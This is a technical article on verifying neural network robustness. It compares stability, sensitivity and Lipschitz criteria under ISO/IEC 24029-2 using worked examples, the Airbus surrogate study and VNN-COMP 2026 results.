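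Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues describe a handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51 percent confidence. If noise lowers the confidence to 49 percent, the label changes although the output has hardly changed. If noise raises it to 91 percent, the label stays the same although the output has changed a lot. In the example network, moving the inputs by up to 0.3 changes neither score by more than 0.6, so standard robustness holds for δ = 0.6, but the label can change. Moving them by up to 0.2 never changes the label, but standard robustness fails for δ = 0.3.

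The two definitions can be connected if the margin at the sample is known. If no score moves by more than δ, the highest score falls by at most δ and any other score rises by at most δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2δ. The label is therefore constant whenever the margin at x̂ exceeds 2δ. In the example network, the margin at (1, 0) is 1 and each score moves by at most 2ε, so the condition is 4ε < 1, which gives the correct limit of 0.25. Certificates based on Lipschitz constants use the same argument.

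Casadio and colleagues tested these relationships on small networks with 30 hidden units, trained on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs. They ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images from each collection, with ε = 0.1. For standard robustness they allowed scores, which lay between −100 and 100, to move by δ = 10. The table shows the share of images for which each property held:

| Training aimed at | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Signs: classification | Signs: standard |
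|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

The traffic-sign network in the last row satisfied standard robustness on 97 percent of images and classification robustness on 4.5 percent. This gap is unsurprising because, by the margin argument, a tolerance of 10 guarantees a constant label only for images with a margin above 20.

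No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any image, and Casadio and colleagues conclude that this property is very hard to guarantee. Their settings contributed to this result. They used L = 10, which at ε = 0.1 limits the change in output to 1, while their test of standard robustness allowed a change of 10. The two tests therefore differ in tolerance as well as in the form of the condition.

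Some researchers recommend avoiding both forms of classification robustness where possible, because they make an unreasonable demand near ambiguous images, where the correct label does change. This objection applies less to ISO/IEC 24029-2, which describes stability criteria as suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar. An engineer who follows that advice would not declare a domain of images ranging from clear 7s to clear 9s.

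### The largest stable domain

A closed stability question, such as whether the variation is under a threshold, is a single verification query. Finding the largest stable domain is an open-ended question that requires a search over many queries, and it has a definite answer only if the engineer first specifies which domains to consider.

For balls around a fixed sample, a label that is constant at one radius is also constant at every smaller radius, because the smaller balls lie inside the larger one. A complete verifier can therefore find the limit by bisection. In the example network, the label can change at 0.3, so the limit lies between 0 and 0.3, and eight queries narrow it down to within about 0.001. An incomplete verifier gives only a lower bound, such as the 0.125 from plain interval arithmetic, and any counterexample gives an upper bound.

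*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls a classifier certifiable if a program can return a positive radius at a given input within which the label is guaranteed to be constant. The radius need not be the largest possible, so a valid certificate for the example network at (1, 0) could be 0.1.

A largest stable domain may not exist when the sides of the box can differ in length. Let x1 move by up to a and x2 by up to b. The network predicts class A when x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5. The smallest value of x1 − x2 in the box is 1 − a − b, so the box is stable exactly when a + b < 0.5. The box with a = 0.4 and b = 0.05 and the box with a = 0.05 and b = 0.4 are both stable. Neither contains the other, and the smallest box that contains both, with a = b = 0.4, is unstable.

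| Domains around (1, 0) | Stable exactly when | Largest stable domain |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of half-width ε | ε < 0.25 | None, but every half-width below 0.25 works |
| Discs of radius r | r < 0.354 | None, but every radius below 0.354 works |
| Boxes of half-widths a and b | a + b < 0.5 | None, and no single limit |
| Sets of any shape | x1 − x2 > 0.5 at every point | All inputs that get label A |

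Squares and discs have no maximum only because the scores tie at the limit. Boxes involve a trade-off between a and b. An engineer who wants the greatest area would choose a and b both just under 0.25, while one who cares most about errors in x1 would choose a close to 0.5 and b close to 0. The same conflict can arise between attributes such as camera angle and brightness, where more tolerance for one may leave less for the other. Allowing sets of any shape removes the conflict, but the answer becomes "all inputs that get label A", which only restates how the network classifies.

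Engineers can also fix the domain and search for the smallest tolerance. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) does this for networks that steer a drone, looking for the threshold L at which each network passes. The test lets the output change by up to L/ε, whereas Lipschitz robustness would limit the change to Lε. At ε = 0.1 the first limit is 100 times the second, so a network can pass the test and still be far from Lipschitz robust with the same L.

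### Stability without correctness

Stability proofs cannot expose a classifier that gives every image the same wrong label, say "ship", because they compare the network's outputs with each other and not with the truth. Three facts together are enough to prove that the network is right throughout D:

1. The network gives the same label everywhere in D.
2. The network's label is correct at one input x0 in D.
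3. The correct label is the same everywhere in D.

For any x in D, the network's label at x equals its label at x0, which equals the correct label at x0, which equals the correct label at x. A verifier can prove the first equality, and one labelled sample supplies the second. The third is about the world rather than the network, so it needs a separate justification.

This explains why ISO/IEC 24029-2 states that a stability criterion relies on "pre-existing information of the expected output", which the developer may already have or may obtain from simulations or solvers. Under a narrow reading, this information is the third fact. The developer knows that the answer should not change but need not know what it is, so the ship network passes. The network fails under a broader reading, in which the developer also knows the answer and names it in the criterion. The list of required contents includes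 "the stability property expected" but not an expected label, so an engineer who wants the broader guarantee has to add one.

One competition benchmark is built from sentences that belong to a "positive" class. For each sentence, rewordings with the same meaning were generated, and the benchmark uses the smallest box in the network's input space that contains all of them. The verifier must determine whether the network labels every point in that box positive, so a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the box fails.

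Researchers often combine the first two facts in a single figure, certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which that classification is provably stable at a given radius. At radius zero, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy (*Lipschitz Thinking*), but at larger radii it can be much lower. One network described by Ladner and colleagues classifies 83.5 percent of small colour photographs correctly, but its certified accuracy is 66.0 percent when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range.

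For regression, the same argument bounds the network's error. If the network's output varies from its value at x0 by at most d, its error at x0 is at most e, and the true value varies from its value at x0 by at most t, then the error anywhere in D is at most d + e + t. When t is large, stability is a poor goal because an accurate network's output must vary too. ISO/IEC therefore advise against using stability properties for chaotic systems, except to compare networks.

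### Stress predictions for aircraft parts

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) applies the reference formula to an industrial regression task at Airbus. Surrogate networks imitate slow engineering simulations. The ones in this paper predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 external loads, using two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each. Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling random inputs near each test point, which took a lot of computation and covered only part of the neighbourhood.

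Their property lets each load vary by up to 5 percent of its own value. The tolerance for each stress depends on the network's original prediction:

- If the prediction is between −10 and 10, the new output must stay within 1 of it.
- Otherwise, the new output must stay within 5 percent of it.

A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs pass. The reference is the network's own prediction, so the test does not measure accuracy. The tolerance is 1 at a prediction of 10, drops to about 0.5 just above 10, and returns to 1 only when the prediction reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found counterexamples mainly for predictions with absolute values above 10, and they describe the rule for small predictions as conservative enough that networks almost never violated it.

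They tested 1,000 points with three methods in sequence. The first was an attack that follows gradients to search for a counterexample. The second was CROWN, an incomplete method that bounds outputs by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. The third was mixed-integer linear programming, a complete method that handles the two sides of each ReLU exactly. Each method received only the points that the earlier ones had left open. The table gives the results for two of their networks, which differ in the number of epochs, or passes through the training data:

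| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, found by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Stable, proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Stable, proved by the complete method | 4 | 23 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 |
| Time for the sequence | 17 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time for the complete method alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

The sequence decided every point, and the complete method alone gave the same totals, so the attack had missed no unstable point. The faster methods decided most points, but the time they saved depended on the network. Leaving out CROWN added only 3 seconds for the first network but 260 seconds for the second. Both networks are small research prototypes, so complete verification is much easier for them than for large image classifiers.

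About 45 percent of the points were unstable, but this does not prove that the networks are bad. Suppose a stress equals the difference between two loads of 100 and 80, so the stress is 20 and the tolerance is 1. If the first load rises by 5 percent and the second falls by 5 percent, the true stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29. A perfect network would fail because its output would change by 9. It is unknown whether such cancellations explain any of the failures, but Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser constraints need investigation. Deciding whether a failure matters requires knowing how much the true stress should change, which is the knowledge ISO/IEC ask for.

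### Robustness queries at the 2026 competition

The annual verification competition, which shows how well tools handle larger networks, has grown quickly. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports eight teams and 12 benchmarks in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won that year, as it had in 2024. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

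The table shows how α,β-CROWN did in 2026 on seven benchmarks that ask whether a classifier keeps its label:

| Benchmark | Queries | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, network with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
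| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The first row comes closest to the one-pixel question in the standard's introduction. Its queries cover changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values of a photograph. The one-pixel queries are easier than the standard's question because the benchmark's designer chose the pixel at random in advance, while the standard's question covers a change to any pixel.

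The designers selected difficult cases, so the percentages do not estimate how often a verifier succeeds on ordinary images. For the two photograph benchmarks, which have 100 and 200 classes, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. As a result, the basic tool SuperSimple verified no images on either benchmark, though it found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner.

The effect of query selection is clearest for the networks trained for certification. The benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 queries, 2,994 (5 percent) timed out, though the rate for one network was 14 percent. The designer then picked ten queries for each network, including three that had timed out, and 37 percent remained unresolved in the competition. A complete verifier can therefore settle most local robustness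 queries on an ordinary test set for networks of this kind, given enough time.

The results for vision transformers need more caution. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, far more than α,β-CROWN's 123. No other tool contradicted it, but a contradiction was unlikely because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, and Brix and colleagues report that the 2024 competition version of the verifier Marabou was unsound on vision transformers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks in 2026, and it did not enter SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that has once revealed unsoundness even in α,β-CROWN. Until another tool or a checkable certificate confirms ACT's 200 proofs, α,β-CROWN's 123 are a safer guide to how many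 of these queries current tools can prove.

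## Sensitivity and the size of output variation

Sensitivity is the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. This is unrelated to sensitivity in medical statistics, which is the share of true cases that a test detects. According to clause 5.4, a sensitivity criterion usually takes the form of "a threshold of variation over a specific domain of variation of the inputs". ISO/IEC consider such criteria especially suited to regression and interpolation, and recommend stability criteria for classification and other decisions.

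### The width of the output reachable set

For a network with a single output f, the output variation on a region D is the largest difference between two outputs:

V(D) = max |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x and x′ in D

The criterion then becomes V(D) ≤ T, where T is the threshold. Since x and x′ are chosen independently, the largest difference is between the highest and lowest outputs on D. V(D) is therefore the width of the output reachable set. Like the pairwise formula for regression, the criterion limits that set's width but not its location.

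With several outputs, the engineer must also choose a distance between outputs. If the distance is the largest change in any one output, V(D) is the largest of the individual widths. If it is Euclidean distance, V(D) also depends on which combinations of outputs can occur. When the inputs of the example network move by up to 0.2 around (1, 0), the scores A and B each have width 0.8, and so do the hidden values h1 and h2. The pairs (A, B) fill a square whose opposite corners are 1.13 apart, but the pairs (h1, h2) fill only a diamond inside a square of the same size, and no two of them are more than 0.8 apart.

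The phrase "domain of variation" could also refer to the amount by which an input may change. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) uses "output variation bound" in this sense, to mean the largest output difference between any two inputs in the input domain that are at most δ apart. In the same square around (1, 0), inputs at most 0.1 apart give values of A at most 0.2 apart. A therefore stays within a threshold of 0.5 under this reading, but not over the whole square, where it varies by 0.8. A bound for small steps still implies a bound for the whole region. Any two points in the square can be joined by a straight line of at most four steps of 0.1, each changing A by at most 0.2, so A cannot vary by more than 0.8.

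ISO/IEC also mention using sensitivity analysis to determine whether a network "stays bounded". A ReLU network's output is always bounded on a box with finite sides, because interval arithmetic returns finite limits, so only the size of the bound is informative there. Without a box, the output can be unbounded. For example, score A equals 2·x1 whenever x1 exceeds the absolute value of x2, so it grows without limit as x1 increases.

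### Bounds from above and below

Any sound method that encloses the outputs gives an upper bound on the variation, and any two inputs in D give a lower bound. A counterexample to a threshold is therefore a pair of inputs. For score A on the square around (1, 0), different calculations settle different thresholds:

| Threshold | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Outputs at (1.1, 0) and (0.9, 0) differ by 0.4 | Counterexample |
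| 0.5 | Outputs at (1.2, 0) and (0.8, 0) differ by 0.8 | Counterexample |
| 1 | Intervals on 25 smaller squares bound the variation by 0.96 | Proof |
| 2 | Intervals on the whole square bound the variation by 1.6 | Proof |

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a tool, Sherlock, that improves both bounds until they nearly meet. It finds the highest output in three steps:

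1. Start at a sample input and follow the gradient upwards until the output stops rising. The output reached is a lower bound on the maximum.
2. Add a small tolerance, 0.001 in their experiments, and ask a mixed-integer solver whether any input gives an output at least that high.
3. If one does, resume the climb from that input. If none does, the raised value is a proven upper bound.

Each successful query raises the value by at least the tolerance, so the search must end. The tool searches downwards in the same way to find the lowest output. For score A, the upward search reaches 2.4 in one step because A is linear on the square. The solver then finds no input with A ≥ 2.401. Together with the matching search for the minimum, this shows that the variation is between 0.8 and 0.802.

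Dutta and colleagues also applied Sherlock to a controller with three inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 200 units. When each input ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, the control signal ranged from −2.688 to 3.003, a variation of about 5.69. An engineer who needs to keep the signal within a motor's rated limits must check both end points, because the variation alone does not show where the range lies.

Computing the range takes one maximisation and one minimisation for each output, as in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020), so a network with ten outputs needs 20 optimisations. A tool that returns only yes or no can be used to find a range by bisection, but this takes many queries. Dutta and colleagues used the early verifier Reluplex this way, and it failed to find a range within an hour for four of six small networks. Sherlock took less than ten minutes on each of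 the six. These timings are from 2017 and don't indicate how fast current tools are.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, instead define "maximum sensitivity" as the largest deviation from the output at a single reference input. This is the smallest tolerance that satisfies the reference formula for regression when the network's own output at that input is the reference. The output variation can be up to twice as large because outputs can deviate from the reference in both directions. For score A around (1, 0), the maximum sensitivity is 0.4 and the output variation is 0.8.

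Xiang and colleagues compute an upper bound on maximum sensitivity layer by layer, using the largest deviation in one layer as the radius for the next. This bound can exceed the actual maximum. In the example, a radius of 0.2 becomes 0.4 after the hidden layer and 0.8 after the output layer, although no score deviates by more than 0.4. To reduce the excess, they divide the input region into small cells, much like the 25 squares in the table, and combine the results.

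When the two inputs must be close together, bounding the highest and lowest outputs separately ignores how close they are. Verifiers therefore model two copies of the network and track the differences between them. Suppose the two inputs in the example are at most 0.1 apart. Each hidden unit then differs by at most 0.2, so interval arithmetic bounds the difference in score A by 0.4. The algorithm in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (2022) instead carries linear expressions for these differences back from the output to the input, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. In the expression for score A, the contributions of x2 cancel, which gives the exact bound of 0.2.

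### Low variation does not imply a constant label

The definitions of stability and sensitivity read as opposites, since one concerns how far the output stays the same and the other how far it varies. If they were exact opposites, a network with low sensitivity would always be stable. For a classifier's scores, this fails in both directions, just as standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other:

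| Region | Range of A | Range of B | Variation of each score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs within 0.2 of (1, 0) | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 | Always A |
| Inputs within 0.05 of (0.6, 0.05) | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.2 | A or B |

With a threshold of 0.5, the region around (1, 0) fails the sensitivity criterion even though every point in it has the same label. The region around (0.6, 0.05) passes, although the label changes from A at the centre to B at (0.55, 0.1), where the outputs for A and B are 1.1 and 1.2.

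Dutta and colleagues give a real example in which a score varies widely but the label stays constant. They took an image that a network classified as the digit 5 and let the pixels vary in a 5-by-10 block in the top left corner. The score for 5 ranged from 9.62 to 13.4, a variation of about 3.8. No other score exceeded 5.71, so the label was always 5. The network would still have failed a sensitivity threshold of 3 on the scores.

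The lowest margin on D equals the highest margin minus the margin's variation, so the label is constant exactly when the highest margin exceeds the variation. Around (1, 0), the highest margin for A is 1.8 and the variation is 1.6, so the lowest margin is 0.2. Around (0.6, 0.05), the highest margin is 0.3 and the variation is 0.4, so the lowest margin is −0.1.

The two criteria also coincide if "output" means the label instead of the scores. Let the output be 1 when the network predicts class A and 0 otherwise. The output's variation is 0 if the label is constant and 1 if the label changes, so any nonnegative threshold below 1 requires a constant label.

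### When the criteria coincide for regression

For regression, the answer depends on which formula the engineer chooses for stability. The table compares each one, for a tolerance d or limits l and u, with the sensitivity criterion V(D) ≤ T:

| Stability formula | Does V(D) ≤ T imply it? | Threshold it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Any two outputs differ by at most d | Yes, if T = d | T = d |
| Every output is within d of the network's own output at a sample in D | Yes, if T = d | T = 2d |
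| Every output is within d of a measured true value | No | T = 2d |
| Every output lies between l and u | No | T = u − l |
| The output is constant, as in the draft of Part 3 | Yes, if T = 0 | T = 0 |

The stability and sensitivity criteria are the same test for the pairwise formula and for constant output. In the third and fourth rows, a network that passes the stability criterion also passes the sensitivity criterion, but the converse does not hold, because limiting how much the outputs vary does not determine where they lie.

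ISO/IEC 24029-2 overstates what a sensitivity criterion can prove when it says that, for regression, such a criterion often allows "a direct proof against a ground truth". A threshold on output variation does not involve the true value, so proving accuracy from a sensitivity criterion requires the same extra facts about the network's error and the true value as proving it from a stability criterion.

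### A reversed note in the defined terms

In a note to the definition of sensitivity, ISO/IEC write that a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". This contradicts the definition. Suppose the same informative changes move one network's output by 0.8 and another's by 0.2. By the definition, the first network is more sensitive, but the note implies that its output is less likely to change.

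ISO/IEC's 2022 draft, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, correctly notes that "Sensitivity is responding to change when input change is informative" and describes stability as not responding to noise. The published edition uses "less likely" in both notes, which is correct only for stability. An editor probably reworded the two notes on the same pattern and missed that sensitivity needed "more likely".

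The error is in the standard itself, not just in one online copy, since the typeset preview of the published edition, ISO/IEC (2023), has the same sentence. ISO/IEC's catalogue entry lists no correction. Readers should follow the definition and clause 5.4, which agree with each other and with the draft. Anyone who receives a report of "high sensitivity" should ask for the measured variation and the domain, because a supplier who relied on the note could be using the term in the opposite sense.

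Even with the correct wording, the notes depend on whether a change in the input should affect the output, and no formula for output variation includes this. A change in brightness is noise for a network that reads road signs, but it is information for one that decides when to switch on the headlights. An engineer can express the distinction with two criteria, a maximum variation for changes that should not matter and a minimum response to changes that should. For the minimum, one pair of inputs whose outputs differ enough proves that the output varies by the required amount somewhere in D, and an upper bound below the minimum disproves it. Proving that the network responds everywhere is harder because the proof must cover every starting input. Near (1, 0), raising x1 by 0.1 always raises score A by 0.2, but raising x2 by 0.1 leaves A unchanged, so score A fails any positive minimum if x2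 carries the information.

### Which inputs drive the variation

Clause 5.4 also assigns sensitivity analysis a second task, which is to find "the inputs which can influence that variance". A threshold on V(D) does not accomplish this, since V(D) is a single number for all inputs together. If "variance" has its statistical meaning, the closest established method is variance-based sensitivity analysis, which treats the inputs as random and divides the variance of the output among them. Its main measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For independent inputs, the first-order index of input i is:

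S_i = Var(E[f | x_i]) / Var(f)

The numerator is the variance that remains after averaging the output over all the other inputs, so S_i is the share of the output's variance due to x_i alone.

A worst-case measure can rank inputs in the opposite order. For example, suppose a small ReLU network computes f = x1 + 200·ReLU(x2 − 0.99), with both inputs uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The x2 term is zero over 99 percent of x2's range and then rises to 2.

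| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance contributed | 0.083 | 0.013 |
| Sobol index | 86% | 14% |
| Largest change in f when only this input moves | 1 | 2 |

Measured by variance, x1 matters about six times as much as x2, but in the worst case x2 matters twice as much as x1. If the climb occupies only the last 0.1 percent of x2's range and still reaches 2, the sensitivity index for x2 falls below 2 percent, while the worst case stays the same. An estimate from 100 random inputs would then miss the climb about nine times in ten.

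Sobol indices also depend on the distribution of the inputs. For the margin 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1 near (1, 0), uniform inputs give each variable an index of 50 percent. If x1 usually stays closer to 1, so that its standard deviation is halved, its index drops to 20 percent. The worst case is unchanged as long as x1 can still reach both ends of its range. ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires a sensitivity criterion to state a domain and thresholds but not a distribution, so a criterion that states only what is required does not determine these indices.

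Xiang and colleagues note that earlier research defined sensitivity as an expected deviation. They accept that such averages help with choosing weights and architectures, but consider them unsound for safety verification. A network with a low average can still produce a dangerous output at a rare input. An engineer deciding which sensor to improve may still prefer the average, because the worst case can depend on a combination of readings that hardly ever occurs.

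If the outputs on D vary by at most V, their variance is at most V²/4 under every distribution on D. This is because all outputs lie within V/2 of the midpoint of their range, and the variance never exceeds the mean squared distance from a fixed point. For score A, V = 0.8, so the standard deviation is at most 0.4. Under a uniform distribution on the square, it is 0.23. A low variance does not guarantee a small variation, since the function with the steep climb has a low variance but a large worst-case variation.

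### Neighbourhoods and confidence in the draft of Part 3

In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe sensitivity as the ability to keep outputs within a neighbourhood "or the variation of the model's confidence". These descriptions conflict, because a network that keeps its outputs closer together is more sensitive by the first description but usually less sensitive by the second. The first description therefore reverses Part 2's definition, as the faulty note does. Elsewhere in the draft, ISO/IEC use "sensitive" in the ordinary sense, for a model whose performance drops after small input changes.

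Confidence and score are also different outputs, so a threshold for one cannot replace a threshold for the other. Suppose the example network converts its scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function, which for two classes depends only on the difference A − B. Around (1, 0), the confidence in class A ranges from 0.55 to 0.86. This variation of 0.31 passes a threshold of 0.5 that both scores fail. Adding the same number to both scores would also change them without changing the confidence.

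In one example from the draft, the tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a sentiment network's confidence in the positive class rises, or at least does not fall by more than a threshold. This check permits an increase of any size, while a limit on V(D) restricts changes in both directions.

The method of judging the result differs too. For such tests, ISO/IEC count the share that fail and compare it with a preset limit. Score A differs by more than 0.5 in about 14 percent of random pairs of inputs from the square around (1, 0). With a permitted failure rate of 20 percent, the network would probably pass this statistical test, although any one of the failing pairs is a counterexample to the same threshold under Part 2.

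## Lipschitz bounds as a measure of sensitivity

A sensitivity threshold limits how far apart two outputs can be on a domain. Much of the research literature instead measures sensitivity as a rate, the change in output per unit of change in input. The Lipschitz constant of a function f on a region D is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in D

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) calls the constant global if D is the whole input space and local if D is a smaller region, such as a box. A local constant can be much smaller than the global one. Score A in the example network has a global constant of 2, but the score is 0 at every point within 0.2 of (−1, 0), so its local constant there is 0.

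### The choice of distance

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and K depends on which norm the engineer chooses. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its gradient takes finitely many values. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that, for a network with one output, K is the size of the largest of these gradients. They measure that size in the dual norm, which gives the largest change in the output that a step of length 1 can cause.

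The margin of class A in the example network is 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1. Its gradient is (2, −2) where x1 exceeds x2 and zero where x1 is below x2. The same function therefore has three different constants:

| Distance between inputs | Size of the gradient (2, −2) | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change of any input | Sum of absolute values | 4 |
| Euclidean distance | Euclidean length | 2.83 |
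| Sum of the changes | Largest absolute value | 2 |

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the input scale, as test distances do. A constant of 2 for pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes 2/255 for values from 0 to 255.

### A Lipschitz constant limits output variation

Let d be the diameter of D, the largest distance between two of its points. For any x and x′ in D,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ K · d

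so the output variation V(D) is at most K·d. To prove a sensitivity threshold T, it is enough to show that K ≤ T/d.

Most tools obtain K by bounding gradients over D, and the proof then requires D to be convex. In a convex region, the straight line from x to x′ stays inside D, so the output changes by at most K times the distance between them. Without convexity, the bound can fail. For example, the function ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has slope 0 on both [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], so bounding its gradient on these two intervals gives K = 0, even though the function equals 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

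A Lipschitz bound is tighter when the norm fits the shape of the region. On the square where each input is within 0.2 of its value at (1, 0), the diameter is 0.4 if distance means the largest change in any input. Score A then has K = 2, so the bound is 0.8, which is the exact variation. With Euclidean distance, K is still 2 but the diameter is 0.57, so the bound rises to 1.13.

For smooth networks, a second constant, which limits how fast the slope can change, can tighten the bound. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) starts from the bound f(x0) + K·ε on a ball of radius ε, then replaces K with the slope at the centre plus a term that depends on this second constant. Suppose K is 10, the slope at the centre is 1, and the slope changes by at most 6 per unit of distance. For ε = 0.1, the first bound allows the output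 to rise by 1, and the second by 0.1 + ½·6·0.01 = 0.13. The second method does not work for ReLU networks because their slope jumps.

### Low variation does not limit the constant

The converse of the implication is false. The function 100·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.001)) is 0 for negative x, climbs with slope 100 until x = 0.001, and then stays at 0.1. The line 0.5·x, which a ReLU network can also compute, has a much smaller slope but varies more on [−1, 1]:

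| Function | Lipschitz constant | Bound K·d | Output variation | Limit K ≤ 1 | Threshold T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100·(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.001)) | 100 | 200 | 0.1 | Fails | Passes |
| 0.5·x | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Passes | Fails |

Ranking two networks by Lipschitz constant can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by variation. Narrowing the climb while keeping its height at 0.1 raises K without limit but leaves the variation unchanged. A small enough K guarantees that a network meets the sensitivity criterion in clause 5.4, but meeting that criterion puts no limit on K.

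It becomes exact if the engineer sets a threshold for every step size. A function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K on D if and only if, for every δ, any two inputs in D at most δ apart give outputs at most K·δ apart. The function with the climb is more sensitive to steps shorter than 0.2, and the line is more sensitive to longer ones. An engineer worried about sensor noise of 0.001 should therefore prefer the line, while one worried about slow drift across the whole range should prefer the function with the climb.

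Casadio and colleagues define Lipschitz robustness around a single sample. It is weaker than a Lipschitz constant on the surrounding ball because it compares other inputs only with the sample, not with each other. At the sample x = −0.1, the function with the climb satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 1, since the output does not rise until the input is 0.1 away from the sample. The function's Lipschitz constant on any ball that contains the climb is still 100.

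### From the margin to a stable radius

A Lipschitz constant can also prove stability. Let m(x) be the margin at x of the class that the network predicts at x0, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of m. Moving from x0 to x lowers the margin by at most K·‖x − x0‖, so the label stays the same at every distance below

radius = m(x0) / K

In the example network, m(1, 0) = 1 and K = 4, which gives 0.25, the exact limit. The other two constants in the first table also give the exact limits, 0.354 for Euclidean distance and 0.5 for the sum of the changes.

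A looser bound on K shrinks the radius. The simplest bound multiplies the norms of the layers. With distance as the largest change of any input, each of the example network's two layers can double a change, as in the layer-by-layer bound of Xiang and colleagues. Each score thus gets a bound of 4, and the difference between them gets 8:

| Calculation | Bound on K | Radius at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
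| Multiply layer norms for each score, then add | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.125 |
| Subtract the output weights first, then multiply | 2 · 2 = 4 | 0.25 |

The second calculation works better because h1 cancels in A − B. Tobler, Syeda and Murray use it with Euclidean distance in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). For each rival class, they multiply the norms of all earlier layers by the length of the difference between two rows of output weights to get a constant.

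Even an exact global constant can give a radius that is too small. At (0, 1), class B leads by 1, so the formula gives 0.25 again. But B keeps winning until each input moves by 0.75, because the margin is flat wherever x1 is below x2. A local constant can certify a larger radius, though still less than 0.75. On the square where each input moves by up to 0.5, the margin's constant is 0, which certifies the whole square. On any larger square, the constant is 4. A local constant holds only inside the region on which the tool computed it, so the certified radius cannot extend beyond that region.

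Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, measured how much local Lipschitz constants increase the certified radius for a handwritten-digit network with three hidden layers of 128 units. They bounded a single constant L for the whole score vector and used the radius m(x0)/(√2·L). The formula includes √2 because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the Euclidean change in the score vector. The product of layer norms was 236. Local constants gave an average certified radius 6.14 times as large as that product did, but the evaluation covered only 20 sampled images.

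### Four ways to compute the constant

**Products of layer norms.** ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so each layer stretches distances by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and the product of these norms bounds K. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the "trivial bound". The bound takes little computation, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. According to Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, it also does not use the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. For the function with the climb, the product is 200, twice the true constant.

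The calculation itself can be unsound. Software often estimates matrix norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose to find the direction the matrix stretches most. No vector is stretched by more than the true norm, so stopping early gives a value that is too low. Tobler and colleagues found a separate bug in an earlier certifier for globally robust networks. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which leaves the true constant almost unchanged. The certifier computed tiny constants and certified 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust to changes of Euclidean length 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found a successful attack within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

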